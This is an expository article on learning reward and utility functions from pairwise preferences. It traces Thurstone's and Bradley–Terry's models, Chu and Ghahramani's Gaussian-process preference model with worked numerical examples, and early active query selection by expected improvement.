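# Learning reward functions from pairwise human preferences: from Gaussian processes to RLHF

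## Before 2005: comparisons, utilities and rewards

Preference-based reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what a person, called the rater, wants by asking which of two options is better. The methods assume that each option has a latent utility, a number that nobody observes directly, and look for the utilities that best explain the rater's choices. A function fitted this way can then score options that the rater never saw. Simulated robots and game-playing programs have learned from such functions, as have chatbots, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

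The statistics of preference learning is much older than its use in machine learning. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) trace the two usual assumptions about a rater's errors to work from 1927 and 1959. They also observe that the preference models used to train language models are similar to those for ordinary objects, differing mainly in that the objects are sequences of states and actions.

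### Why ask for comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and somebody has to specify the rewards. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials*, used the method on simulated patients to search for good chemotherapy schedules. They set the reward at −60 for a patient's death, +15 for a month that ended with no tumour left, +5 for a marked fall in tumour size or in toxicity, and −5 for a marked rise in either.

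The penalty for death was large because survival is the main endpoint of most late-stage trials, but there is no medical basis for choosing exactly 60. On this scale, a death cancels the reward for four tumour-free months, so a schedule that killed slightly more patients could still score higher if it cleared enough tumours. If a death scored −600 instead, the best schedule might well be different.

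In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues cited the −60 as a "striking though telling example" of an arbitrary reward. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues added that the reward needed four thresholds and eight scores, and that Zhao and colleagues had themselves noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results. Fürnkranz and colleagues proposed to work from comparisons instead, and later reran the cancer simulation that way. They also gave everyday examples from football and chess. In football a corner is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, though few people could say by how much. Chess annotators mark a move as good or dubious, and a position as slightly or decisively better for White, without stating how often White would win from there.

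Statisticians had reached the same view. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, came to the subject through taste and smell tests, which have no natural measuring scale and quickly tire the tasters. Tasters find it easier to judge two samples at a time than many.

Comparisons still require hard trade-offs. A doctor who prefers one course of treatment to another has weighed survival against toxicity, but does not have to say how much toxicity a given gain in survival is worth. Each answer to a two-way question also carries at most one bit of information, so a learner may need many comparisons.

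### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

An observer who compares the same pair twice does not always give the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone set out to measure this inconsistency. In his model, each time an observer looks at an item, such as a specimen of handwriting, they form an impression of how good it is. The impression varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, which is the specimen's place on the scale (in present terms, its utility). When comparing two specimens, the observer chooses the one that gives the higher impression at that moment.

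Suppose the impressions of options *i* and *j* follow normal curves with means $u_i$ and $u_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, and fluctuate independently. Their difference is then normal too, with variance $\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2$, and the observer prefers *i* whenever the difference is positive. In the notation of *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), with $u$ for the mean, this gives

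$$P(i \succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $i \succ j$ means that the rater prefers *i* to *j*, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, the area to the left of a given point.

Thurstone's full law has one more term, for correlation between the two impressions. A generous mood may improve an observer's impression of both specimens (positive correlation), while a very fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse (negative correlation). Thurstone thought it safe to set the correlation to zero for complex specimens such as handwriting. The simplest version, which he called Case V, also gives every option the same amount of noise.

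If each option in Case V has noise with standard deviation 1 and the utilities differ by 1, the difference between the impressions has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$, so the probability of preferring the better option is $\Phi(1/1.41)=\Phi(0.71)\approx 0.76$. Psychologists used the formula in reverse, to estimate utility differences from choices. If an observer picks *i* over *j* in 76 of 100 trials, their estimated utilities differ by about 1.

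### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives each option a positive "worth" $\pi_i$ and makes the probability of winning a comparison equal to the option's share of the combined worth. With utilities defined as the logarithms of the worths, $u_i=\log \pi_i$, the same rule depends on a difference:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

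Ernst Zermelo had already used the Bradley–Terry model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about twenty separate derivations of it. One of the simplest requires that if the odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C, they are 6 to 1 that A beats C. Applying that rule to every triple gives the Bradley–Terry model. The model therefore cannot fit a rater who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever the utilities.

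A link function turns a difference in utility into a probability of preference. Thurstone's law uses the normal curve (a probit link), and Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve (a logit link), where a utility difference of 1 gives a preference probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$.

The gap between 0.76 and 0.73 comes mostly from the models' different units. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe the logit link, too, as the result of noise on each option, but the noise follows a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution instead of the normal. Standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a difference of 1 is smaller relative to the noise. If the Bradley–Terry scale is stretched so that both models give 0.76 at the same point, they still disagree about lopsided pairs. At three times that distance, the worse option has a 1.7 per cent chance of winning under Thurstone's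 law and a 3 per cent chance under Bradley–Terry. This seldom matters much on real data. Bradley reports very similar results from the two models, and Hamilton and colleagues agree. Bradley–Terry became the standard choice in language-model training.

Bradley illustrates the fitting with a taste test of four variants of one product, comprising 372 comparisons. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 tastings. Maximum likelihood finds the worths that make the recorded answers most probable. The procedure starts with equal worths and adjusts them until they settle, typically after about ten rounds. The fitted worths for variants 1 to 4 were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. They give variant 2 a 0.83 chance of beating variant 1, against 0.80 in the data. Nobody had tasted variants 3 and 4 side by side, but the model can still predict that variant 3 would win with probability 0.62, and the whole field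 relies on this ability to predict many comparisons from a few.

Fitting utilities to comparisons can fail when one option wins every comparison it enters, because its best-fitting utility is then infinite. Pooling raters is riskier because the output doesn't reveal the problem. Bradley retells a small example in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose diet 1 in one comparison out of ten, and the other chose it in seven out of ten. Their pooled answers showed no significant difference between the diets, even though the judges disagreed sharply. Thurstone had recognized this danger in 1927 and allowed his law to be used on a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudice.

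### What comparisons leave open

Both formulas contain only the difference $u_i-u_j$, so an option's utility has meaning only relative to the others. If three options have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, changing these to 100, 101 and 103 leaves every predicted probability the same, and no number of comparisons could distinguish the two sets. Anyone who fits the model must therefore choose a convention for where zero lies. Thurstone assigned zero to one specimen, while *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero.

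The unit of utility is just as conventional, because it comes from the noise. The reward-modelling paper *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a logistic curve applied to $\mu/s$, the difference in utility divided by a noise scale. Multiplying $\mu$ and $s$ by ten changes nothing observable. People usually fix the noise scale at 1, so a rater who makes more random errors appears to have weaker preferences. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone looked back on his law and called its unit of measurement "frankly subjective", though he valued the checks of internal consistency that came with it.

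Noise that varies between options further distorts the estimated distances between them. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with specimens A, B and C, where the noise on B is one and a half times that on A, and the noise on C is one and a half times that on B. B is one unit above A, and C is one and a half units above B. Observers will prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time, and C to B equally often. A model that assumes a single noise level would therefore estimate the two distances as equal, although the second is one and a half times the first.

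If a rater's preferences were perfectly consistent, their answers would reveal only the order of the options. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that any increasing transformation of the utilities would then explain the answers equally well. The size of the difference between two utilities can be inferred only from how often the rater chooses the option with the lower utility, and only if the link function describes those errors correctly.

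### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning involves decisions made over time. For example, a cleaning robot might move along a corridor of three squares, with a charger on square 3. The state is the square the robot is on, and the actions are moving left and moving right. The reward is −1 for each move and +10 for reaching the charger. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always go right". A trajectory is a record of the states visited and the actions taken, such as starting on square 1, going right to square 2, and going right again to square 3.

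The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Here it is −1 for the first move and −1 + 10 = 9 for the second, a total of 8. Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, and with γ = 0.9 the return is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. In the usual formulation, which Fürnkranz and colleagues set out before departing from it, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

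$$V^{\pi}(s)=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of starting in state *s* and following policy π (a different use of the letter from Bradley's worths), and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step *t*.

A rater who compares whole trajectories is in effect comparing returns. Adding a constant to the return of every trajectory preserves their order, but a constant added to the reward for every move cancels only when the two trajectories have the same length. Suppose the robot bumps into the left wall before going to the charger. This detour takes three moves and has an undiscounted return of 7, so it loses to the direct route, which takes two moves and has a return of 8. Adding 2 to the reward for every move raises the detour's return to 13 and the direct route's to 12, so the detour now wins.

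An agent that maximizes expected reward needs more than a ranking of outcomes. To choose between a safe course and a gamble, it averages over the possible outcomes, and the average depends on how far apart their rewards are. The question about the −60 therefore also applies here. If the reward is learned from comparisons, the distance between the rewards for a death and a cure depends on the noise model.

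Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons. It searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal. This requires someone who can do the task well, whereas comparisons require only someone who can tell which attempt went better.

### Gaussian processes

In their basic form, the models of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry give each option a separate score, and an option that nobody has compared gets none. This works for four recipes but not for room temperatures, or anything else with endless possible settings, because a learner then has to use evidence about one option to estimate the scores of similar ones.

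A Gaussian process does this. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The kernel is the function that sets how strongly the values at two points vary together. A common choice, for a single input, is the squared-exponential kernel

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

with the overall variance set to 1 here. The length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Let the unknown function be someone's utility for room temperature, with a length scale of 2 degrees. The correlations at three temperatures are then:

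| | 18 °C | 19 °C | 22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18 °C** | 1 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| **19 °C** | 0.88 | 1 | 0.32 |
| **22 °C** | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1 |

Before we observe any data, the utility at each temperature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose we then learn that the utility at 18 degrees is exactly 1. The best estimate for 19 degrees rises to 0.88, and its standard deviation falls to 0.47. At 22 degrees, the estimate rises only to 0.14, and the standard deviation barely changes, at 0.99. The Gaussian process thus gives an estimate at every temperature, with a standard deviation that is larger where the data are less informative. With a shorter length scale, each observation informs a narrower range of temperatures. If the length scale were 1 degree, the correlation between the utilities at 18 and 19 degrees would fall from 0.88 to 0.61.

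The starting distribution also determines what comparisons leave open. Its mean of 0 fixes the free constant, and its limited spread keeps the estimated utility of an option that wins every comparison finite. Neither comes from the rater, so with few answers the estimates depend heavily on the modeller's choice of kernel and length scale.

A standard Gaussian process learns from noisy readings of the function itself, such as "the utility at 18 degrees is about 1", but raters cannot supply such readings. In 2005, Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani avoided this problem by combining a Gaussian process with a probit link.

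## 2005: the Gaussian-process preference model

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) presents a method for learning utilities for items with measurable features. Earlier systems had learned from a driver's choices between routes or from experts' comparisons of beef cattle. Chu and Ghahramani's method estimates one utility per item, whereas most existing methods turned each comparison into a yes-or-no classification problem, so their calculations grew with the number of comparisons. The method also gives a probability for each prediction, which moves towards one half where there is little evidence.

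### The prior and the likelihood

Suppose there are $n$ items, and $x_i$ lists the features of item $i$, such as the amounts of butter and sugar in a recipe. The model places a Gaussian process with mean zero on the utility function $u$, and the kernel supplies the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the $n$ utilities. Chu and Ghahramani mostly used the squared-exponential kernel, extended to $d$ features:

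$$K(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{d}\left(x_i^l-x_j^l\right)^2\right).$$

Here $\kappa=1/\ell^2$, so a large $\kappa$ means a short length scale, and every utility again has a prior variance of 1.

The likelihood says how probable the rater's answers are, given the utilities. For each comparison the model uses Thurstone's Case V, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each item:

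$$P(v \succ w \mid u)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{u(v)-u(w)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}.$$

Unlike Thurstone's scale values, $u$ is a function of the items' features. For $m$ comparisons, the model multiplies the $m$ probabilities together, as if the rater's errors were independent. Bayes' rule then combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior distribution over the utilities:

$$P(\mathbf{u}\mid D)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{u}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{u}\right)\prod_{k=1}^{m}\Phi(z_k),$$

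where $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of utilities and $D$ is the set of answers.

In a small example, recipes A and B have nothing in common, so their utilities have a correlation of 0. Recipe C resembles A, so their utilities have a correlation of 0.8, but C's correlation with B is 0. The noise $\sigma$ is 1. The rater has made one comparison, preferring A to B.

### Finding the most probable utilities

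The posterior is not a normal distribution, and in 2005 nobody had an exact formula for it. Chu and Ghahramani began by finding its peak, which is the set of utilities that minimizes

$$S(\mathbf{u})=-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ln\Phi(z_k)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{u}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{u}.$$

The sum is small when the utilities fit the answers well. The other term penalizes utilities that are far from zero or differ sharply between similar items. Chu and Ghahramani proved that $S$ is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature to choose each step, finds the minimum in simple cases.

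At the peak, the utilities satisfy $\mathbf{u}=\Sigma\beta$. Each comparison contributes to $\beta$ by pushing the winner's utility up and the loser's down by the same amount,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. An unexpected answer pushes harder than an expected one. With $\sigma=1$, the push is 1.08 if the current utilities favour the loser with $z=-1$, but only 0.04 if they already favour the winner with $z=2$. The matrix $\Sigma$ then passes each push on to similar items.

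In the example, A and B are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so A's utility equals the push it receives. B's utility is the negative of A's, so $z=\sqrt{2}\,u_A$. The condition for the peak becomes $z=\phi(z)/\Phi(z)$. The solution is $z=0.506$, because $\phi(0.506)=0.351$, $\Phi(0.506)=0.694$ and $0.351/0.694=0.506$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $u_A=0.358$ and $u_B=-0.358$.

### Measuring the uncertainty

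To estimate how wrong the utilities at the peak might be, Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the peak. Its covariance matrix is $(\Sigma^{-1}+\Lambda)^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is the curvature of $-\ln\Phi$ at the peak, summed over the comparisons. More comparisons add curvature, which narrows the distribution.

For the single comparison between A and B, the curvature works out at 0.256, and

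$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}0.256&-0.256\\-0.256&0.256\end{pmatrix},\qquad (\Sigma^{-1}+\Lambda)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.83&0.17\\0.17&0.83\end{pmatrix}.$$

The comparison reduces the standard deviation of each utility only from 1 to 0.91. It reduces the variance of the difference between them from 2 to 1.32 but leaves the variance of their sum at 2, because it provides some information about how A compares with B but none about whether both are good or both are bad.

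### Predicting the next answer

For any pair of items $r$ and $s$, including items that the rater has never seen, the model gives

$$P(r\succ s\mid D)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_r-\mu_s}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+V_{rr}+V_{ss}-2V_{rs}}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the posterior mean and $V$ the posterior covariance. The $2\sigma^2$ in the denominator is the rater's own noise, which stays however many questions the rater answers. The remaining terms are the posterior variance of the utility difference. This is epistemic uncertainty, and further comparisons reduce it. A reward model that outputs only one score per item has no such terms.

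If the rater compares A and B again, the predicted chance of the same answer is $\Phi(0.716/\sqrt{2+1.32})=\Phi(0.393)=0.65$. Leaving out the epistemic uncertainty gives $\Phi(0.716/\sqrt{2})=0.69$. The exact answer is 2/3, so including the uncertainty gives a slightly low prediction here, but a closer one. The exact value follows because the two noisy judgements share the same true difference, whose prior variance equals that of the noise, which gives them a correlation of 1/2. Two such variables are both positive with probability 1/3, and the first is positive with probability 1/2, so the probability that the second is positive given the first is $(1/3)/(1/2)=2/3$.

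The rater never compares recipe C with another recipe, but its estimated utility still rises to $0.8\times0.358=0.286$ because it resembles the winner. The standard deviation of this estimate falls from 1 to 0.94. The model predicts that the rater would prefer C to B with probability 0.64.

The printed formula for the variance of new items contains the inverse of $\Lambda$, which does not exist. Because comparisons cannot fix the zero point of utility, $\Lambda$ has no curvature when all the utilities shift together. Chu and Ghahramani suggest adding a small number to the diagonal. Rearranging the algebra avoids the problem entirely:

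$$V=\Sigma_t-k_t^{\top}\Lambda\,(I+\Sigma\Lambda)^{-1}k_t,$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the prior covariance of the new items and $k_t$ their covariance with the old ones.

Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the value of the uncertainty estimates with a simulated rater, Alice, whose favourite room temperature depends on whether she is exercising, working or relaxing. After 19 comparisons of temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees, none of them involving 18 degrees, a Gaussian-process model's prediction of whether she would prefer 20 degrees to 18 was uncertain. After 40 comparisons, the model predicted with near certainty that she would, although she had still not compared those two temperatures.

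### Setting the kernel and the noise

The calculation so far takes $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ as given. Chu and Ghahramani chose the values that maximize the evidence, which is the probability of the recorded answers after averaging over all the utilities that the prior allows. The Laplace approximation provides a formula for it:

$$P(D\mid\kappa,\sigma)\approx e^{-S(\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{MAP}})}\;\left|I+\Sigma\Lambda\right|^{-1/2},$$

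where $\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{MAP}}$ is the peak. For the single comparison of A and B it gives $0.610\times0.813=0.496$. The exact value is 0.5, since either recipe could have won.

A single comparison gives no information about how noisy the rater is, because the exact evidence is 0.5 for every value of $\sigma$. When the comparison is repeated, consistent answers favour a low estimate of noise and contradictory answers favour a high one. If the rater prefers A both times, the exact evidence is 0.40 with $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.28 with $\sigma=2$. If the rater prefers A and then B, it is 0.10 with $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.22 with $\sigma=2$.

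With many comparisons, a standard optimization routine can find good values of $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ using the gradient of the log evidence. It can also fit a separate $\kappa$ for each feature, which should end up near zero for features that don't affect the answers. The method needs no held-out comparisons, which is useful when a rater will answer only a few questions. The evidence may have several peaks, so Chu and Ghahramani advise trying several starting points and keeping the result with the highest evidence.

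### Experiments on computed preferences

The main experiment used five standard regression datasets, in which each item has features and a known target value. In the Boston Housing data, for example, the items are neighbourhoods and the target is the typical house price. Chu and Ghahramani turned the datasets into preference data by labelling the item with the higher target value in each pair as preferred. For each dataset they drew between 100 and 1,000 comparisons at random for training and 20,000 for testing, and repeated this 20 times.

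They compared the Gaussian process with a support-vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin. They turned each comparison into two training examples for the support-vector machine, one labelled +1 and the other −1. They tuned this method by cross-validation, first on a grid of 49 settings and then on a finer grid of 81. The error rates below are the percentages of test comparisons each method got wrong.

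| Dataset | Training comparisons | Features | Support-vector method | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, separate $\kappa$ per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.01 | 14.43 | 16.56 |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.37 | 17.78 | 18.26 |
| MachineCpu | 500 | 6 | 15.31 | 12.12 | 12.86 |
| Boston Housing | 700 | 13 | 13.30 | 12.85 | 10.44 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.76 | 17.29 | 17.35 |

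The basic Gaussian process had the lower error on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone. On MachineCpu, the difference was about 640 fewer mistakes in 20,000. Using a separate $\kappa$ for each feature clearly helped only on Boston Housing. On Pyrimidines, where the method had to set 27 such values from 100 comparisons, the average error rose.

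These results show that the model can recover an ordering from a sample of comparisons, but they provide little evidence about human preferences. The answers came from the target values instead of human raters, so they never contradicted one another and a single utility function explained them all. With no human errors to model, the noise term could only account for whatever the kernel failed to fit.

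A further test, closer to human judgement, used 201 medical documents that experts had graded as definitely relevant, possibly relevant or not relevant to a search query. The experts had graded the documents one at a time rather than comparing them, so Chu and Ghahramani derived comparisons from the grades. They trained both methods on 100 to 1,000 of these comparisons and tested them on the rest. The two methods did about equally well.

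Error rates also leave much of the model untested. The predicted winner is always the option with the higher posterior mean, because the variance in the denominator changes the probability but never moves it across one half. So the experiments did not check whether outcomes predicted with probability 0.65 occurred 65 per cent of the time, although such probabilities were one of the model's main attractions.

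Benavoli and Azzimonti later applied the same kind of model to real choices by 679 people travelling between Montreal and Toronto by train, plane, bus or car. They treated each choice as a preference for the chosen option over each alternative. They trained the model on 70 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The model predicted 84 per cent of choices correctly with a linear utility function, the usual assumption in economics, and 90 per cent with a squared-exponential kernel. This supports using a flexible utility function, though these choices too were about means of transport with four simple features.

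### What the calculation costs

The slowest step operates on an $n\times n$ matrix, where $n$ is the number of distinct items. Its computing time grows with $n^3$, so doubling the number of items multiplies it by eight. Extra comparisons between the same items add almost no computing time.

In the document test, Chu and Ghahramani timed one round of each method's central calculation. The Gaussian process's time hardly changed as the number of comparisons rose, but the support-vector method's time grew roughly as the number of comparisons to the power 2.2, so ten times as many comparisons take about 160 times as long. The 201 documents allow more than 12,000 comparisons between documents of different grades, so the support-vector method soon becomes slow.

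This advantage depends on using the same items repeatedly. If every comparison involves two new items, as may happen when a robot never repeats a movement exactly, then $n=2m$ and the computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons.

### Ranking options within a context

People also rank a fixed set of options differently in different circumstances. Researchers call these rankings label preferences. In an example from Benavoli and Azzimonti, a person's ranking of brownies, fruit cake and ice cream changes over the year. The day is the item with features, and the desserts are the labels.

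Chu and Ghahramani handled this by giving each label its own Gaussian process. If $u_a(x)$ is the utility of label $a$ in context $x$, the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is $\Phi\big((u_a(x)-u_b(x))/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)\big)$. The rest of the calculation is much the same. Ordinary classification also fits this form, because labeling a picture as a 3 means preferring the label "3" to each of the other nine digits.

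On five classification datasets, the Gaussian process got fewer comparisons wrong than the support-vector method, and the difference was significant on two. On Satimage, a dataset with six classes, it got 4.0 per cent of comparisons wrong, against 4.8 per cent for the support-vector method, but it picked the wrong class more often, 15.2 per cent of the time against 14.2 per cent. Both gaps are small, but they show that a model can get more comparisons right without choosing the best option more often. When learned utilities are used to select a single best option, it is therefore important to measure how often that choice is right, since a model with high average accuracy over all pairs can still choose the wrong one.

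### Better approximations

The Laplace approximation matches the posterior only near its peak, and the posterior is lopsided. When A beats B, A is unlikely to be much worse than B but may still be much better. The distribution of the difference between their values therefore has a longer tail on the side where A is better, which a normal curve cannot reproduce because it is symmetric.

In the example this hardly matters, because the noise is as large as the prior spread of the utilities. But if the prior variance of each utility were 50, with $\sigma$ still 1, then after one win for A the difference in utility between A and B would be 3.0 at the posterior's peak, while its exact posterior mean would be 7.9. The Laplace approximation would give a 0.75 chance that A would win again, when the exact value is 0.94. These probabilities depend only on the ratio of spread to noise, so a prior variance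 of 1 and a noise $\sigma$ of 0.14 would give the same ones. The approximation is therefore less accurate for a very consistent rater than for a noisy one.

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga found the same weakness in a larger test in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020). They generated 45 comparisons among 25 points from a known curve and set the prior variance to 50. They also tried expectation propagation, which again fits a normal distribution but aims to match the posterior's mean and spread, not just its peak. Both approximations missed the strong skew of the exact posterior. In another test that mixed comparisons with numerical readings, the Laplace approximation heavily underestimated the mean, while expectation propagation inflated the variance to compensate for the skew.

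Chu and Ghahramani had used both the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (2005), their companion paper on graded ratings. Benavoli and colleagues report that expectation propagation generally did better there, but the preference paper used only the Laplace approximation.

*Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) proved that the 2005 model's exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, a generalization of the Gaussian process that allows lopsided distributions. A computer can sample utility functions from it by adding draws from a normal distribution to draws from a truncated one, and can then average over the samples. Benavoli and Azzimonti report that this is more accurate than fitting a normal distribution to the posterior. However, the sampling uses a matrix with one row for each comparison, so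 extra comparisons add more computation than they do with the normal approximation.

For large datasets, they recommend variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Combined with a small set of representative points, it can reduce the computation to an amount proportional to the number of comparisons. They used this approach for tennis results and film recommendations.

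The original approach is still used alongside these methods. *DT-PBO* (2025), a paper on finding a person's favourite option through comparisons, describes the Gaussian-process prior, probit likelihood and Laplace approximation as a standard combination, then proposes an alternative based on decision trees. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) credits the likelihood to Chu and Ghahramani and builds on it.

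### Changing the model of the rater

A better approximation does not help if the likelihood is wrong. Chu and Ghahramani attached noise to items but multiplied the comparison probabilities as if each comparison had new noise. This is reasonable if the rater looks at both items afresh for every question, but not if the rater tastes three equally good recipes once and then reports that A was better than both B and C. A has a one in three chance of beating both, but the product gives $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. The model therefore treats A's two wins as stronger evidence than they are.

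Benavoli and Azzimonti demonstrated the effect using Alice's room temperatures. They drew one random error for each temperature, as a draught might cause, and generated 80 comparisons from the results. The product likelihood fitted the errors as if they were real preferences and understated the uncertainty. When the model treated each temperature's error as an additional unknown, shared by all the comparisons involving that temperature, it recovered the true curve much more accurately.

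Their tutorial keeps the Gaussian process and replaces the likelihood to suit other kinds of rater. One version lets the rater report that two options are indistinguishable when their utilities differ by less than a threshold. Another gives the rater several utilities, such as comfort and suitability for exercise, which can conflict. Changing the kernel can also accommodate cyclic preferences, where a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

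A change of kernel also links the original model to ordinary classification. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) showed that Chu and Ghahramani's model is equivalent to a Gaussian-process classifier whose inputs are pairs of items and whose kernel is

$$k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=K(x,x')+K(y,y')-K(x,y')-K(y,x').$$

In the recipe example, the covariance between the difference A − B and the difference C − B is $0.8+1-0-0=1.8$, out of a possible 2, so the rater's answer about A and B is strong evidence about C and B. Reversing a pair reverses the sign of its difference, so the model cannot rank A above B and B above A at once.

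This built-in structure helps when the rater has a utility function. Benavoli and Azzimonti trained three classifiers on 130 simulated comparisons of rooms that varied in temperature and humidity, tested them on 60 more, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The classifier with the preference kernel got 95 per cent right, against 86 per cent for a standard Gaussian-process classifier and 85 per cent for a small neural network. When two training answers implied a third, it always predicted the third correctly, while the others did so 94 per cent of the time. However, the simulated answers came from a utility function, so the test favoured the model that assumed one.

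### No agent and no choice of questions

Chu and Ghahramani's model learns the utility of complete items. It has no states, transitions or returns, so it cannot divide a trajectory's utility among its steps or improve a policy. The model could compare trajectories as items if each were described by a list of features, but a separate method would still have to find better behaviour.

The closest the paper came to an acting agent was a simulation of single decisions, none of which affected later ones. The agent knew only the probability of each of ten possible states of the world and had to choose among two to ten actions. The simulation ranked the actions by expected utility, using a randomly generated table of utilities, and the learner had to predict the rankings for new probabilities. From 50 examples, the Gaussian process predicted the rankings clearly better than the support-vector method,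 especially when there were many actions.

Chu and Ghahramani also drew the learner's comparisons at random, which wastes a human rater's time on questions whose answers the model can already predict. They noted that a learner could instead calculate how much each possible answer would reduce the entropy of the posterior, a measure of how spread out it is, and ask the question with the largest expected reduction. They left this to future work, and Chu discussed active learning the same year in a workshop talk, *Extensions of Gaussian Processes for Ranking* (posted in 2007).

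## 2007 to 2020: choosing which comparison to ask for

Ten recipes have about 3.6 million possible rankings. Since each answer carries at most one bit, a learner needs about 22 answers on average to identify the right ranking, even if the rater is perfectly consistent and the learner chooses its questions well. A badly chosen question can waste an answer. For example, if a consistent rater has put A above B and B above C, asking them to compare A and C adds no information.

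Finding only the best recipe takes nine answers, because each answer eliminates one recipe. A learner that needs a single good option should therefore ask different questions from one that needs a utility for every option. Either learner can choose its questions with an acquisition function, a formula that scores every possible question, by asking the one with the highest score.

### Expected improvement

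*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) describes a program meant to help computer graphics artists design surfaces. The settings that control how a simulated surface reflects light have names like "Fresnel reflectance coefficient" and interact in ways that are hard to predict. But an artist can easily see which of two surfaces looks better, so the program shows pairs of images and fits Chu and Ghahramani's model to the artist's choices.

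An artist who wants one good surface has no use for an accurate ranking of the ugly ones. Brochu and colleagues therefore treated the task as a search for the peak of the utility function. They adopted expected improvement, a rule from engineering design. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest estimated utility so far, and the model gives a new option $x$ a utility with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, the rule scores $x$ by the average amount by which it would beat $\mu_{\max}$, counting a shortfall as zero:

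$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=(\mu(x)-\mu_{\max})\,\Phi(d)+s(x)\,\phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu(x)-\mu_{\max}}{s(x)}.$$

The paper prints the formula with $\mu_{\max}-\mu(x)$ instead, which is the version for finding a minimum.

In the earlier recipe example, A has beaten B and has the highest estimated utility, 0.358. Recipe C, which resembles A, has mean 0.286 and standard deviation 0.94. Suppose a recipe D, unrelated to the others, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected improvement is 0.34 for C and 0.25 for D, so the learner would next ask for a comparison between C and A. A learner that always chose the option with the largest standard deviation, a common rule at the time, would try D.

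Brochu and colleagues compared these two rules on invented functions with several peaks. In two dimensions, expected improvement gave a better result after 20 questions than the largest-standard-deviation rule gave after 50. In six dimensions, neither rule came close to the highest peak within 50 questions, and the researchers thought it unacceptable to ask a real user more than that.

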